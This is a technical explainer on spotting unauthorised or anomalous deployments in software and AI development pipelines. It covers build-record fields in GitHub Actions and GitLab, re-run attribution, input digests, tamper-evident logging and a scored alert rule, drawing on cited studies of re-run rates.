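# Detecting Unauthorised and Anomalous Deployments in AI Development Pipelines

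## How a change reaches production, and what makes a deployment unauthorised

A deployment pipeline is the chain of automated services that turns a change in source code into software running in production, the servers that users reach. AI developers use the same kind of pipeline as other software companies, and they send models through it as well as code. An unauthorised deployment is one that nobody can trace to both an approved change and an approved decision to release. An intruder can cause one, but so can an employee in a hurry or a script that runs when it shouldn't. The evidence for all of these is in the pipeline's records, but interpreting them requires knowing what an ordinary release looks like.

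### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer at a company that runs a chatbot notices that long conversations lose their first message, and she fixes the code that trims them.

She works in a version control system, most likely Git, which keeps the history of a set of files. When she commits the fix, Git creates a commit, which is a snapshot of the files together with the author, the time and a reference to the previous commit. Git identifies the commit by a hash, a string of characters computed from its content, so a different state of the code gets a different hash. A branch such as "main" is a label that can point to one commit today and another tomorrow, so a record of what the company built needs to include the hash, not just the branch name.

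The developer then proposes her change for the main branch, and a colleague reviews the difference between the old and new code and approves it or sends it back. Much of the vocabulary for this step comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between its source and its users. The highest level of SLSA's Source track requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. Their approval must cover the final version, so any edit made after the review needs another look. Reviewed code that moves to a different branch generally needs a new review too. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from these requirements, for example Dependabot, a bot that updates libraries. A change can then reach the main branch without a second person having read it.

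The colleague approves, and the developer merges the change into the main branch. Git often creates a new commit at this point, with a new hash. An approval of the old hash doesn't cover the new one unless the review system stores the link between them.

The merge sets off a continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests code automatically when some event, called the trigger, occurs. Here the trigger is a push, the arrival of the merged commit on the main branch. Microsoft's *Explore events* lists a schedule, a manual start and a call from an outside system as other triggers for GitHub's CI service. The service then follows a workflow, a file of instructions stored in the repository with the code. Each execution of a workflow is a build, even if it produces nothing to release. Each build uses the version of the workflow file that belongs to the triggering commit or branch, according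 to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, so a record of the commit is normally enough to identify which instructions ran. It isn't enough to identify every input, because many builds download libraries that can change while the commit stays the same.

The build produces an artifact. For the chatbot, this is a container image, which packages the program with the libraries it needs; elsewhere it might be a software package or a file of model weights. The artifact's digest, a hash of its bytes, identifies it exactly. The CI service uploads the image to a registry, the store from which servers download it. SLSA's *Terminology* describes a registry as a mapping from a changeable name to an unchangeable artifact, and publishing as an update to that mapping. The name "chatbot-server, latest" can therefore refer to different images at noon and one o'clock.

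Deployment is the last step. A person or a rule selects an artifact, and the production servers start running it. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains how a team can require human approval at this step. A job that targets production waits until one of up to six listed reviewers approves it, and the team can forbid people from approving deployments they started themselves. Both settings are optional, and by default administrators can bypass the protection. Many teams don't require approval for each deployment and deploy every merge that passes its tests. In that case, the decision to deploy is made in advance, in a rule that one person wrote and, ideally, another approved.

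### The four records behind an authorised deployment

*Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (Dhandapani, 2025) analyses a typical pipeline with much the same stages and treats each one as a place where an attacker can get in. The hand-overs between stages matter most for detection, because one thing can replace another there without anyone noticing.

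Gavrilov and Ylli (2026), in *The Artifact Promotion Control Model*, argue that teams commonly ask the wrong question about production. "Did we build the latest code?" has no stable answer, since the latest code changes with every commit. They prefer "Which approved artifact is currently deployed?" Answering that takes four records, each pointing to the one before it:

1. an approved change, meaning a commit that the people responsible for the code agreed to;
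2. a build of that change, meaning a run of the CI service on that commit;
3. the artifact from that build, identified by its digest;
4. a decision to deploy that artifact, by a person or by an approved rule.

If the four connect without a break, the deployment is authorised. If one is absent or points to something else, the deployment is unauthorised, whatever the motive. Google enforces something close to this on Borg, the internal system that runs its services. According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), production software and configuration must be properly reviewed, checked in, built verifiably and authorised.

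Any of these records can be missing, and SLSA's catalogue of known attacks includes an example for each of the first three. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, a contractor with repository access pushed a commit, without proper approval, that redirected funds to himself. In the case of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, an attacker published software that was not built from its claimed source code, so users could not rely on the public code to see what they had installed. In the Codecov case, an attacker used leaked credentials to place a file directly in the storage from which customers downloaded, so they received an artifact that no legitimate build had produced.

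The fourth record can be missing even when there is no attacker. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* gives the example of a developer who accidentally deploys a test binary to production. That binary may well have come from a reviewed commit and a clean build, but nobody decided to release it.

An unbroken chain of records still doesn't prove that the software is safe. Attackers compromised the build platform at SolarWinds and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. Somebody checking the four records could still have found an approved change, a build of it, a matching artifact and a decision to ship.

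The opposite mistake, reading a missing record as a missing approval, is easier to make. Gavrilov and Ylli report on a production web application that they release and operate themselves. The team agrees on each release in its development forum and tags the commit in source control, but the pipeline checks neither the agreement nor the tag. It deploys whatever file arrives in the release store and does not record who uploaded it. The team may have agreed to every release, yet an auditor with only the pipeline's records would have to flag them all. A claim that nobody can trace a release depends on where people have looked, so a first search that finds no record is a reason to search further.

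In an emergency, such as when a service is down, Google lets engineers override the check to run code that nobody has reviewed. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, the engineer must submit a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code. Both the central security team and the team that owns the service receive a notification. Such a deployment lacks the usual approval, but the record gives an investigator the engineer's name and stated reason as a starting point.

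### What an AI pipeline adds

The chain above starts from a commit to source code. A large part of what determines an AI product's behaviour can change without one. Besides code, an AI pipeline deploys:

- model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training;
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message;
- configuration, such as which model version answers which users, or how strict a content filter is;
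- datasets, both those that go into training and those that a deployed system looks things up in.

Any of these can alter what users see while the code's commit hash stays exactly as it was.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, supplied the best-known case in May 2025. In the early hours of 14 May somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes, called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident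 in February too. This is all the company's own account. Taken at face value, it describes a missing first record, and for a kind of change that may not involve a build at all. A team that watches only its builds could miss it completely.

The obvious remedy is to put everything on that list through the same chain as code. Google already does this with configuration. By default, a production service's flags and parameters go through the same review as its source code. But Google names the iterative development of machine learning code as one of a few cases that don't lend themselves to human review before deployment, and says only that it uses "alternative controls" there. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a September 2025 industry summit proposed treating models, datasets, fine-tuning pipelines and even the actions of AI agents as supply-chain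 artifacts with their own records. Only ten practitioners from eight companies attended, so the proposal shows what some in the field want but can hardly be called established practice.

A pipeline can fail to cover parts of a release in ordinary software too. Gavrilov and Ylli's application includes a background program on a separate server, and for a time their pipeline did not update it. After a release, the program kept running the previous version's code, with no error message, until someone restarted it. An AI service that stores its weights and prompts separately has more places where this can happen.

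Besides shipping releases, AI pipelines launch training jobs, which produce new weights, and evaluation jobs, which test a model against a set of tasks. Researchers deliberately repeat these jobs using the same code with different data or random starting values, so a second run on an unchanged commit is normal.

Coding agents are programs in which a language model writes code, runs the tests and tries again. They can push commits and start builds without a person present, and they account for a growing share of builds. Logs used to show fairly clearly who had started a build. Now an entry with a developer's name on it may mean that she started the build, or that an agent using her credentials did. Participants at the summit suggested giving agents their own identities, which would at least distinguish the two cases.

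### Why unchanged commits and bursts deserve a look

Tracing all four records for every build would be thorough, but it takes time and depends on complete records. Two signals in the CI service's log are quicker to check and can suggest where to look first: a rebuild of an unchanged commit, and a burst of builds.

A build normally happens because someone changed the code. A repeat build of the same commit must have another reason, which might be a changed input that the commit doesn't cover, or a person who wants a new artifact under an already approved hash. A person can consider perhaps a few releases an hour, so a burst of thirty builds in ten minutes suggests that no one is deciding on each of them and that they come from a script, an agent or a stolen credential.

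Both signals are usually harmless. Rebuilding an unchanged commit is a standard function of CI services. GitHub's *Re-run workflows and jobs* explains that anyone with write permission can re-run a workflow for up to 30 days, at most 50 times, and that each re-run uses the original commit. People do this when a download fails or a test times out. Scheduled builds also run every night, even when no code has changed. Bursts happen when a team merges a week's work before a deadline or a bot updates twenty libraries at once. They can also be accidental, as when a workflow pushes a commit that triggers the same workflow again. To prevent such loops, GitHub does not start new runs for events that a workflow causes through its built-in access token, with two exceptions.

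A deployment anomaly with a harmless cause can still have consequences. On three days in August 2026, Gavrilov and Ylli's pipeline received a second artifact while the first was still rolling out, and the platform rejected the second update each time. By then the deployment script had already published the newer web pages, so new pages ran with old server code until the next successful run. Live users were still on a separate installation of the application at the time. This happened in three of the 36 production runs in their record, and no attacker was involved.

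How much attention these signals can get depends on volume. Gavrilov and Ylli's team made 22 releases in 29 days, few enough for one engineer to remember each of them. A larger company is in a different situation, and an invented one will serve for the calculations that follow. It has 50 release workflows, and each averages 2 builds an hour around the clock. That makes 100 builds an hour, or

50 × 2 × 24 = 2,400 builds a day.

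An employee who spent one minute on each build would need 40 hours to check one day's builds. The rate of 2 an hour is also only an average. A healthy workflow will have some hours with no builds and others with four or five, so a rule that raised an alarm whenever the count wasn't 2 would go off all day.

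## Recording every build so that anomalies can be seen

To spot a rebuild or a burst of builds, a company has to compare each build with earlier ones, so it needs a log of the same details about every build, including those that seemed routine at the time. CI services already collect most of these details, but they store them in several places and don't keep all of them for long.

### The fields of a build record

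The table below lists twelve fields worth keeping, with their names in GitHub Actions (GitHub's CI service) and GitLab (a rival platform that calls a build a pipeline).

GitHub uses one set of names in the record of a run, which a program outside the build can request, and another for the variables that the build itself can read. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for workflow runs* documents the first set, and its *Available contexts* documents the second. The table uses the first set where possible and the second for `ref`, `workflow_sha` and the runner. The GitLab names come from GitLab's *Predefined CI/CD variables reference*.

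| Field | What it is for | GitHub Actions | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit hash | identifies the source code | `head_sha` | `CI_COMMIT_SHA` |
| Branch or tag | shows which label the build started from | `ref` | `CI_COMMIT_REF_NAME`, `CI_COMMIT_TAG` |
| Run number | separates one build from the next | `run_number` | `CI_PIPELINE_IID` |
| Attempt number | separates a re-run from the first attempt | `run_attempt` | no equivalent; count the retried jobs |
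| Trigger | shows why the build started | `event` | `CI_PIPELINE_SOURCE` |
| Original actor | names the account that started the first attempt | `actor` | `GITLAB_USER_LOGIN` |
| Actor who started this attempt | names the account behind a re-run | `triggering_actor` | `GITLAB_USER_LOGIN`, in manual jobs only |
| Workflow file and its version | identifies the instructions | `path`, `workflow_sha` | `CI_CONFIG_REF_URI` |
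| Start time | places the build in a sequence | `run_started_at` | `CI_PIPELINE_CREATED_AT`, `CI_JOB_STARTED_AT` |
| Runner | identifies the machine that did the work | `runner.name`, `runner.environment` | `CI_RUNNER_ID` |
| Artifact digest | connects the build to what runs in production | the team must add it | the team must add it |
| Deployment target | shows where the artifact went | environment name in the run's review history | `CI_ENVIRONMENT_NAME` |

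GitHub Actions gives each build three numbers that are easy to confuse. `run_number` counts the runs of one workflow from 1 upwards, so two workflows in the same repository can each have a run 314. The run's `id` is unique within the repository. Re-running a build leaves both numbers unchanged and increases `run_attempt` by one. A log therefore needs the repository, `id` and `run_attempt` to give each entry a unique key.

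The log should record the full form of the branch or tag, because a bare name such as "v2.1" could be either. In GitHub's full form, a branch begins with `refs/heads/` and a tag with `refs/tags/`. A tag is a label that people normally expect to stay on one commit, often to mark a release. Before a pull request (a proposed change) is merged, GitHub runs the workflow on a temporary merge branch, so the `sha` that the build reads can differ from the `head_sha` in the run's record. The log should use one of the two consistently.

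GitHub's run record links to the artifacts but has no digest, so the team has to compute and add one. For deployments that need approval, GitHub keeps a review history with the reviewer's account, the decision, a comment and the target environment. This history documents the decision to release, which is the last of the four records behind an authorised deployment and belongs in the same log entry as the digest.

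A workflow that saves all its variables would also save the build's access token, and GitHub advises caution about exporting these variables. Records can also be collected from outside the build, but GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for a search by date, commit or actor. If the invented company with 100 builds an hour kept all its workflows in one repository, one search for a whole day would miss 1,400 of the 2,400 builds. Searching in six-hour slices, of about 600 builds each, would avoid this.

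### What a re-run keeps from the original build

A re-run on GitHub is a further attempt at an existing run. According to GitHub's *Re-running workflows and jobs*, it can repeat all the jobs in the run, only the failed ones, or a single job. GitHub allows re-runs for 30 days. Each re-run uses the original event's commit and branch or tag, even if the branch has changed since. It also has the privileges of the person who started the original run, even if someone else requests the re-run.

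Until 2022, a re-run on GitHub took its permissions and secrets (such as passwords for other systems) from the person who requested it. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* explains that this was a problem when someone else had started the first run. GitHub switched to the original actor's privileges so that re-runs would behave consistently, and it kept both names on record.

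Suppose Alice merges a change on 1 September and goes on holiday. On 20 September an intruder with Ben's stolen password re-runs the build:

| Attempt | Date | `actor` | `triggering_actor` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 September | alice | alice |
| 2 | 20 September | alice | ben |

Suppose an intruder uses Ben's account to re-run a build that Alice started. If the log records only `actor`, Alice appears to have started both attempts, and the security team might disable her account and leave Ben's open to the intruder. If the log records only `triggering_actor`, it correctly names Ben for the second attempt but doesn't show that the re-run used Alice's privileges. If Ben has no access to production secrets, the team could conclude that the re-run had none either, when it had Alice's access. Searching GitHub for Ben's builds may not find the re-run, because GitHub defines its `actor` filter by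 the user who created the push.

The sample pipeline record in GitLab's *Pipelines API* has a single user field, and a retry keeps the pipeline's ID, so the pipeline record alone may not show who requested the retry. Records of individual jobs are more useful because, when someone starts a job by hand, `GITLAB_USER_LOGIN` identifies that person even if someone else started the pipeline. According to GitLab's *CI/CD pipelines*, only people who may push or merge to a protected branch can retry jobs on it.

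Re-running only the failed jobs produces a run with some results from the first attempt and some from the second. A log with one line per run can't show which attempt each result came from, so a team that often re-runs failed jobs should record the attempt number for each job. Earlier attempts are still available from GitHub, which returns them one at a time by number, so a collecting program that finds attempt 3 should also fetch attempts 1 and 2.

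### How one commit comes to have several builds

Apart from a re-run, a commit can get a second build in these ways:

- somebody starts the workflow by hand while the branch still points to the same commit;
- a schedule starts it;
- another program starts it through the API, the interface that a service offers to programs;
- somebody pushes a tag for a commit that already has a build, or moves an existing tag to such a commit.

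Each of these is a new build of an old commit, with a new run number and attempt number 1. The commit hash is the same every time, so the log has to include the trigger and the tag to distinguish them. The pseudocode below sorts a GitHub build into these classes. Its "tree" is a hash of the files alone, which is explained in the next part.

```
function classify(build, log):
    if build.run_attempt > 1:
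        return "re-run"

    earlier = older entries in log with the same
              repository, workflow and head_sha

    if earlier is empty:
        if an older entry has the same repository, workflow and tree:
            return "new commit, old files"
        return "first build"

    if build.event is "schedule":             return "scheduled"
    if build.event is "workflow_dispatch":    return "manual start"
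    if build.event is "repository_dispatch":  return "API call"

    if build.event is "push" and build.ref is a tag:
        if an older entry has the same tag on another commit:
            return "moved tag"
        return "new or repeated tag"

    return "other"
```

The comparison stays within one workflow because a single push often starts both a test workflow and a release workflow, and these are not repeats. "Other" covers cases such as a branch moved back to an older commit, or a workflow that runs for both pushes and pull requests and so can build one commit twice within seconds.

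A build recorded as a "manual start" may have been started by a program. GitHub uses the `workflow_dispatch` event for workflows started by hand, but programs can also send it through the API, and they can request re-runs the same way. GitLab lists `web`, `api` and `trigger` as separate sources. The function classifies a tag that moves to a commit with no earlier build as a first build, so a team that releases from tags should check for moved tags separately.

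On GitLab, several child pipelines started by one parent on the same commit should not count as repeats, nor should the empty pipeline record that GitLab creates even when a developer skips the build. A project can also subscribe to another project, so that a new tagged release in the other project starts a pipeline on the latest commit of the subscribing project's default branch. If the user who set up the subscription deletes their account, these pipelines continue to run with that user's permissions for seven days.

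Starting a build manually can also change what it does. GitLab lets the person starting the build set variables first, and an example in its documentation uses one to select the deployment target. The default is "canary", usually a small trial deployment, and the alternatives include "production". Two manual builds of the same commit could therefore deploy to different places. GitLab displays these variables only if the project's owner turns the setting on, so the build record should include them, except for any passwords.

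### New commits with old files

A build can also have a new commit hash but the same files as an earlier build. Git allows empty commits, which change no files, and developers sometimes make one just to trigger a build. An empty commit still gets a new hash because its timestamp and parent commit are different, so a search for repeated commits misses it.

Git also computes a tree hash, which covers only the names, permissions and contents of the files in the snapshot. GitHub includes it in the run record as `tree_id`. An empty commit has the same tree hash as the commit before it. If a developer undoes her last change with a new commit, the new tree hash matches that of the commit two steps back, so each build's tree hash should be compared with those of all earlier builds.

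Ordinary merges also produce matches. If nobody else has changed the main branch in the meantime, merging the chatbot fix creates a new commit with exactly the files that the colleague reviewed. This match helps connect the approval of the old commit hash to the new one.

### Same commit, different inputs

Two builds of the same commit may use different material. Many builds start from a base image, a container image with an operating system and common tools, and refer to it by a name such as "python:3.12", which can later point to a different image. A re-run on GitHub uses the same commit and the same branch or tag, but it may well download a newer base image.

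An input digest makes such changes visible. It is one hash over everything that the team records as going into a build, and a program can compute it as follows:

1. List the inputs in a fixed order: commit, workflow file, dependencies, base image, configuration, data and weights.
2. Replace every changeable name with a hash of the content. "python:3.12" becomes the digest of the image that the build actually downloaded. The dependencies become the hash of the lock file, which lists the exact version of each library.
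3. For an input with many files, such as a dataset, hash each file, sort the hashes by file name and hash the resulting list. For an input that the build doesn't use, write "none".
4. Put each input on its own line, with its name, and hash the whole text.

With H as the hash function (SHA-256, for example) and ∥ for joining the lines:

input digest = H(commit ∥ workflow ∥ dependencies ∥ base image ∥ configuration ∥ data ∥ weights)

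The order has to be fixed because swapping two lines would change the hash even if every input stayed the same.

Suppose the chatbot's team builds the same commit on three days. The team keeps its system prompt in a configuration store outside the repository, and each build copies the current prompt into the container image. The publisher updates the base image on Tuesday, and somebody edits the prompt on Wednesday. The other inputs don't change. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

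| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 4e1a | 4e1a | 4e1a |
| Base image | 1f08 | b92d | b92d |
| Configuration, including the system prompt | a3c5 | a3c5 | 0d7e |
| Input digest | 58f3 | e417 | 2bc9 |

If the team checked only the commit, Tuesday's and Wednesday's builds would look like repeats. The input digest is different each day, and the separate lines show why, so the log should keep both. Tuesday's change is probably a routine update. Wednesday's could affect every answer the chatbot gives, so the team should look for an approval of the new prompt. If a Thursday build still has the digest 2bc9, none of the recorded inputs has changed.

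If the servers fetch the prompt while they are running, as Grok's may have done, editing it doesn't start a build, so the log needs a separate entry for each prompt change, with the hash of the text, the account that made the change and the time.

Workflow files from other repositories and the image a job runs in are easy to leave out of the list of inputs. A GitHub workflow can use files from other repositories, which may change while its own commit stays the same. GitHub lists these files and their commits under `referenced_workflows` in the run record, and the workflow line of the input digest should cover them. GitLab's `CI_JOB_IMAGE` gives the image's name, so the team has to look up its digest.

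The runner also has its own software. Participants at the 2025 industry summit told Rahman and colleagues that they can't always find out how often GitHub updates its runner images or which tools are on them, and that they increasingly treat these images as dependencies. They also discussed cutting off a build's network access once it has downloaded its dependencies. This would help because the build couldn't then fetch anything unlisted.

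### Where the log has gaps

A developer can build a container image on her own laptop and upload it to the registry without using the CI service, so the CI log will have no record of the build. To find such builds, the team has to compare the digests in the registry and on the production servers with those in the log. A digest with no matching build might be a developer's experiment or, as at Codecov, a file that an intruder put there. Rahman and colleagues report that participants at the summit stressed that registries should verify which workload is uploading an artifact before accepting it. A registry that accepted uploads only from the CI service would reject the image from the laptop.

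Old evidence also disappears. GitHub keeps a build's detailed logs and its artifacts for a limited number of days, 90 in its documentation's example. The detailed log may be the only place that shows which base image a build downloaded. If the team's own log is short, the classification suffers as well: once the earlier builds of a commit have dropped out, a fresh build of it looks like a first build. Keeping the records for longer costs little. At a generous 2 kilobytes per record, the invented company's 2,400 builds a day would need

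2,400 × 2 kB × 365 ≈ 1.75 GB a year.

People can delete records, too. According to GitHub, anyone with write access to a repository can delete a run, and the same access lets them re-run a build. In GitLab, deleting a pipeline requires the Owner role or administrator access. Deletion also removes the pipeline's jobs, logs and artifacts, and GitLab warns that it is irreversible. GitHub's run numbers offer a partial check, because each new run of a workflow gets the next number. If a log goes from 312 to 314, somebody has probably deleted run 313, but the gap doesn't show who deleted it or what the run built.

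It is safer to copy each build's record, as soon as the build starts and again when it ends, to a store where the pipeline's administrators have no permission to edit or delete records. A separate program should do the copying, because if the workflow reported on itself, anyone able to change it could make it send false details.

The team can also chain the records together, so that each one includes a hash of everything before it:

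hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ∥ recordₙ)

Changing record 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every hash after it. An administrator with control over the whole store could still recompute the chain from that point on. To catch this, the team can send the latest hash every day to somebody the administrator doesn't control, such as an auditor, who can later check whether the chain still contains it.

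## Flagging rebuilds of unchanged commits

The simplest detector has one rule: raise an alert when a workflow builds a commit that it has built before. Using the classes of repeated build from the log, a program can apply it in two lines:

```
if classify(build, log) not in ["first build", "new commit, old files"]:
    raise_alert(build)
```

New commits with old files stay outside the rule because ordinary merges produce them all the time.

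Some repeats come from dropped downloads and nightly schedules. Others have causes such as these:

- A flaky test, one that passes or fails at random on the same code, happens to fail, and the developer re-runs the build.
- A newcomer to an open-source project proposes a change. GitHub holds the build until a maintainer approves it, and the approved build counts as a second attempt.
- The publisher of a base image fixes a security hole, and the team rebuilds its unchanged code on the new image.
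- A release misbehaves, and the team rolls back by building the previous commit again. (A team that kept the old artifact can deploy it without a build.)

An unauthorised rebuild would appear in the log alongside harmless ones, so whether the rule is usable depends on how many harmless rebuilds there are for each unauthorised one.

### How often developers re-run builds

Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, counted re-runs in 1,960 active open-source Java projects with at least 150 stars (users' bookmarks) and 250 commits. Of the 4,879,460 builds they collected from September 2023 to August 2024, 155,488 (3.2%) were re-runs, defined as builds with a `run_attempt` above 1.

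In 102,878 of these cases, the first attempt had never run because GitHub was waiting for a maintainer to approve it, so most were not really repeats. Somebody chose to run the remaining 52,610 builds again. Of these, 35,634 (67.73%) were flaky, meaning that at least one job both failed and succeeded on the same code. The other 16,976 had no such job, and include builds that kept failing and builds that had passed the first time.

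Flaky tests accounted for 65% of the flaky failures, network problems for 15.8%, and trouble fetching dependencies for 6.3%.

The paper's totals are slightly inconsistent. One passage gives a different build total, 4,861,768. The number of projects with a flaky build is 1,055 in the abstract and 1,005 in the results, and only 1,005 fits the stated 51.28%. The breakdown by number of re-runs adds up to 80 builds too few. None of these discrepancies changes the rates enough to matter here.

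An earlier count comes from *Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020), which found that developers restarted 1.72% of the 3.3 million builds monitored over ten weeks in 2019. Travis CI, a CI service that was popular before GitHub had its own, overwrote a build's record when somebody restarted it, so the researchers saved each build's start time and checked later whether it had changed. They missed builds that somebody restarted within seconds, so 1.72% is an undercount.

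Ge and Zhang note that their 3.2% rate is nearly twice the Travis CI rate, and they name GitHub's approval mechanism as one reason. Approvals more than account for the gap, since without them the rate is 1.08% (52,610 ÷ 4,879,460), lower than on Travis CI.

### What the rule would cost

Suppose these rates carry over to the invented company with 2,400 builds a day. Alerting on every re-run would then produce

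2,400 × 155,488 ÷ 4,879,460 ≈ 76 alerts a day.

Suppose also that one rebuild a month is unauthorised and that it always triggers an alert. The precision, or the share of alerts that are correct, is then one divided by the number of alerts that month.

| Alert on | Share of builds | Alerts a day | Alerts in 30 days | Right about once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every re-run | 3.19% | 76 | 2,294 | 2,300 alerts |
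| re-runs except approvals | 1.08% | 26 | 776 | 780 alerts |
| re-runs except approvals and flaky builds | 0.35% | 8 | 250 | 250 alerts |

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, alerting on every re-run would take almost 13 hours of work a day. The second version would take a little over four hours, and the third about 80 minutes. Even with the third, reviewers would read 249 harmless cases for each real one, and after a few weeks of that people tend to stop reading carefully.

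The figure of one unauthorised rebuild a month is invented. Neither Ge and Zhang nor Durieux and colleagues looked for such rebuilds, so nobody can get the true rate from their data. If there were one a year, about one in 3,000 of the third version's alerts would be correct.

The two filters also differ in when a team can use them. GitHub marks a build that is waiting for approval with the outcome `action_required`, so a program can recognise it immediately. The company's release workflows would rarely start from a stranger's proposal, so 26 is a more realistic starting point than 76. But a team can identify a flaky build only after the re-run has finished, when a release workflow may already have published something, so the third row describes a review after the event.

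The third version's estimate of 8 alerts a day also depends on Ge and Zhang's high share of flaky builds. On Travis CI, only 46.77% of restarts turned a failing build into a passing one, and at that rate the third version would leave 14 alerts a day.

These counts cover only re-runs, but the simple rule would also flag fresh builds of old commits. If all 50 workflows had a nightly build and nobody merged anything over a weekend, the scheduled builds would add 50 alerts each day.

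Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Red?*, offer some evidence on how ordinary such builds are. They studied 30.9 million runs on the default branches of 43,936 GitHub repositories, from February to September 2026, and looked for failing streaks, which are unbroken series of failures between two successes. About a third of the streaks (33.8%) began on the same commit as the last success. The share depended heavily on the trigger:

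| What started the first failing run | Streaks that began on an unchanged commit |
|---|---|
| push | 0.2% |
| manual start | 67.6% |
| schedule | 68.7% |
| activity in another workflow | 78.6% |

These are shares of failing streaks, so a team can't use them to calculate how many alerts to expect. They do suggest that runs not triggered by a push usually build an unchanged commit. A rule that flagged every rebuild of an unchanged commit would be useless for scheduled workflows.

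The team can take a scheduled build off the alert list if the reviewed workflow file contains that schedule and the build ran at the set time. The team should still compare the build's inputs, because few people watch scheduled builds. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues point out that GitHub sends notifications about a scheduled workflow only to the person who last changed its schedule, and only if that person has opted in.

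### Four ways to narrow the alerts

The outcome of the earlier build is a good first thing to check when someone rebuilds an unchanged commit. Retrying a failed build has an obvious reason, so a rebuild is more unusual if the earlier one succeeded.

In open-source projects, only a minority of restarts repeat a successful build. On Travis CI the share was 17.17%, and these builds passed again 92.62% of the time. Durieux and colleagues compared the projects, running times and configurations but could not explain why developers had restarted them. At OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, developers request a repeat by writing "recheck" in a comment. Brus, Maipradit and colleagues (2025), in *Rechecking Recheck Requests in Continuous Integration*, found 412,518 such requests over ten years, of which 353,700 followed a failed build and the remaining 14% or so did not.

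Companies may be different. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) examined 142,387 jobs in 81 projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company that runs its own GitLab server. A job is one part of a build, such as running the tests. Repeats made up 16.23% of the jobs, and 51% of the repeats followed a success. Developers had repeated 11% of all successful jobs.

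Engineers at TELUS attributed this to silent failures, in which a job reports success without having done its work. For example, a job might report that it built a container image when no new image has reached the registry. The researchers then counted every repeat of a successful job as a sign of a silent failure. They concede that this overlooks other reasons for repeating a job, such as redeploying after a scheduled clean-up of the servers. The count would also have included any unauthorised re-runs.

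At TELUS, late repeats of successful builds are too common for a long delay to be much of a warning sign. The median delay after a success was 6.9 hours, and over 35% of those repeats came more than a day later. (Another passage in the paper puts this share at 52%, which can't be right if the median is 6.9 hours.) Developers who need a build to work usually retry it quickly, and the median delay after a failure was 11.4 minutes.

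Suppose the invented company flagged only re-runs that follow a success. If 17% of its 26 daily re-runs did so, as on Travis CI, there would be about 4 alerts a day, and about 1 in 130 would be correct. At the 51% found at TELUS, there would be 13 alerts a day, and about 1 in 400 would be correct. The team can apply this filter as soon as a re-run starts, but needs the outcome of each earlier attempt. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues had to fetch 204,106 earlier attempts separately, because a build that failed and then passed would otherwise have looked like a plain success.

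The next check is whether the workflow can publish, because one that only runs tests can't release anything to users. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues had a language model sort workflows by purpose, and it classified 23.4% as publishing releases and 1.7% as deploying software to a running environment. A company that watches all its workflows could probably drop most of its alerts by ignoring workflows that can't publish. It should judge this by the credentials a workflow can use, since a workflow called "test" may still have a password for the registry.

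All 50 workflows at the invented company can publish, so the team would have to look at individual jobs. At TELUS, a successful test job had 89% higher odds of being repeated than a successful deployment or release job, after the researchers controlled for other factors. Repeating a successful release job is therefore less common than repeating a successful test, so the team can rank it higher.

A third check is whether the account or trigger is new to the workflow. A team might count an account as new if it hasn't started or re-run that workflow in the past 90 days. For a re-run, the account is in the `triggering_actor` field.

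A manual start of a workflow that normally runs on pushes is one example of a new trigger. Developers rarely switch triggers, even when builds keep failing. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues report that 92.8% of failing streaks with more than one failure kept the same trigger throughout. This check works only for fresh builds, because a re-run keeps the trigger of the original. Neither check helps against an intruder who controls the account of the person who normally makes the releases.

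The last check is to compare digests. A changed input digest is suspicious only if nobody approved the new input. The artifact digest is harder to interpret because two legitimate builds from the same inputs often produce different bytes. But if the artifact digest matches the earlier build's and the artifact went to the same place, the team can usually close the alert.

### A scored example

Each check adds points to a score instead of acting as a strict filter, because a strict filter would discard a build that failed just one check. The weights below are invented, and a team would adjust them to its own log.

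| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| The previous build of this commit succeeded | 2 |
| The workflow can publish or deploy | 2 |
| The account is new to the workflow | 3 |
| The trigger is new to the workflow | 2 |
| A recorded input changed without approval | 3 |

Somebody reviews a build immediately if it scores 7 points or more, and within a day if it scores 3 to 6. Builds with lower scores stay in the log.

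Here are four rebuilds from the invented company. The last continues the case of Alice and Ben, but the new image also includes a system prompt that somebody edited without approval.

| Rebuild | Earlier success | Can publish | New account | New trigger | Unapproved input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer re-runs her release build after a test times out | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
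| The nightly schedule rebuilds the chatbot on an approved new base image | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| An engineer on call rolls back by building last week's commit by hand | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| The intruder re-runs Alice's build from Ben's account | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The rollback is a false alarm, but it scores almost as high as the intrusion. Such false alarms take little time to handle, because rollbacks are infrequent and the engineer can explain each one in a minute. Lowering the weights until the rollback is no longer flagged would also make the intrusion harder to detect.

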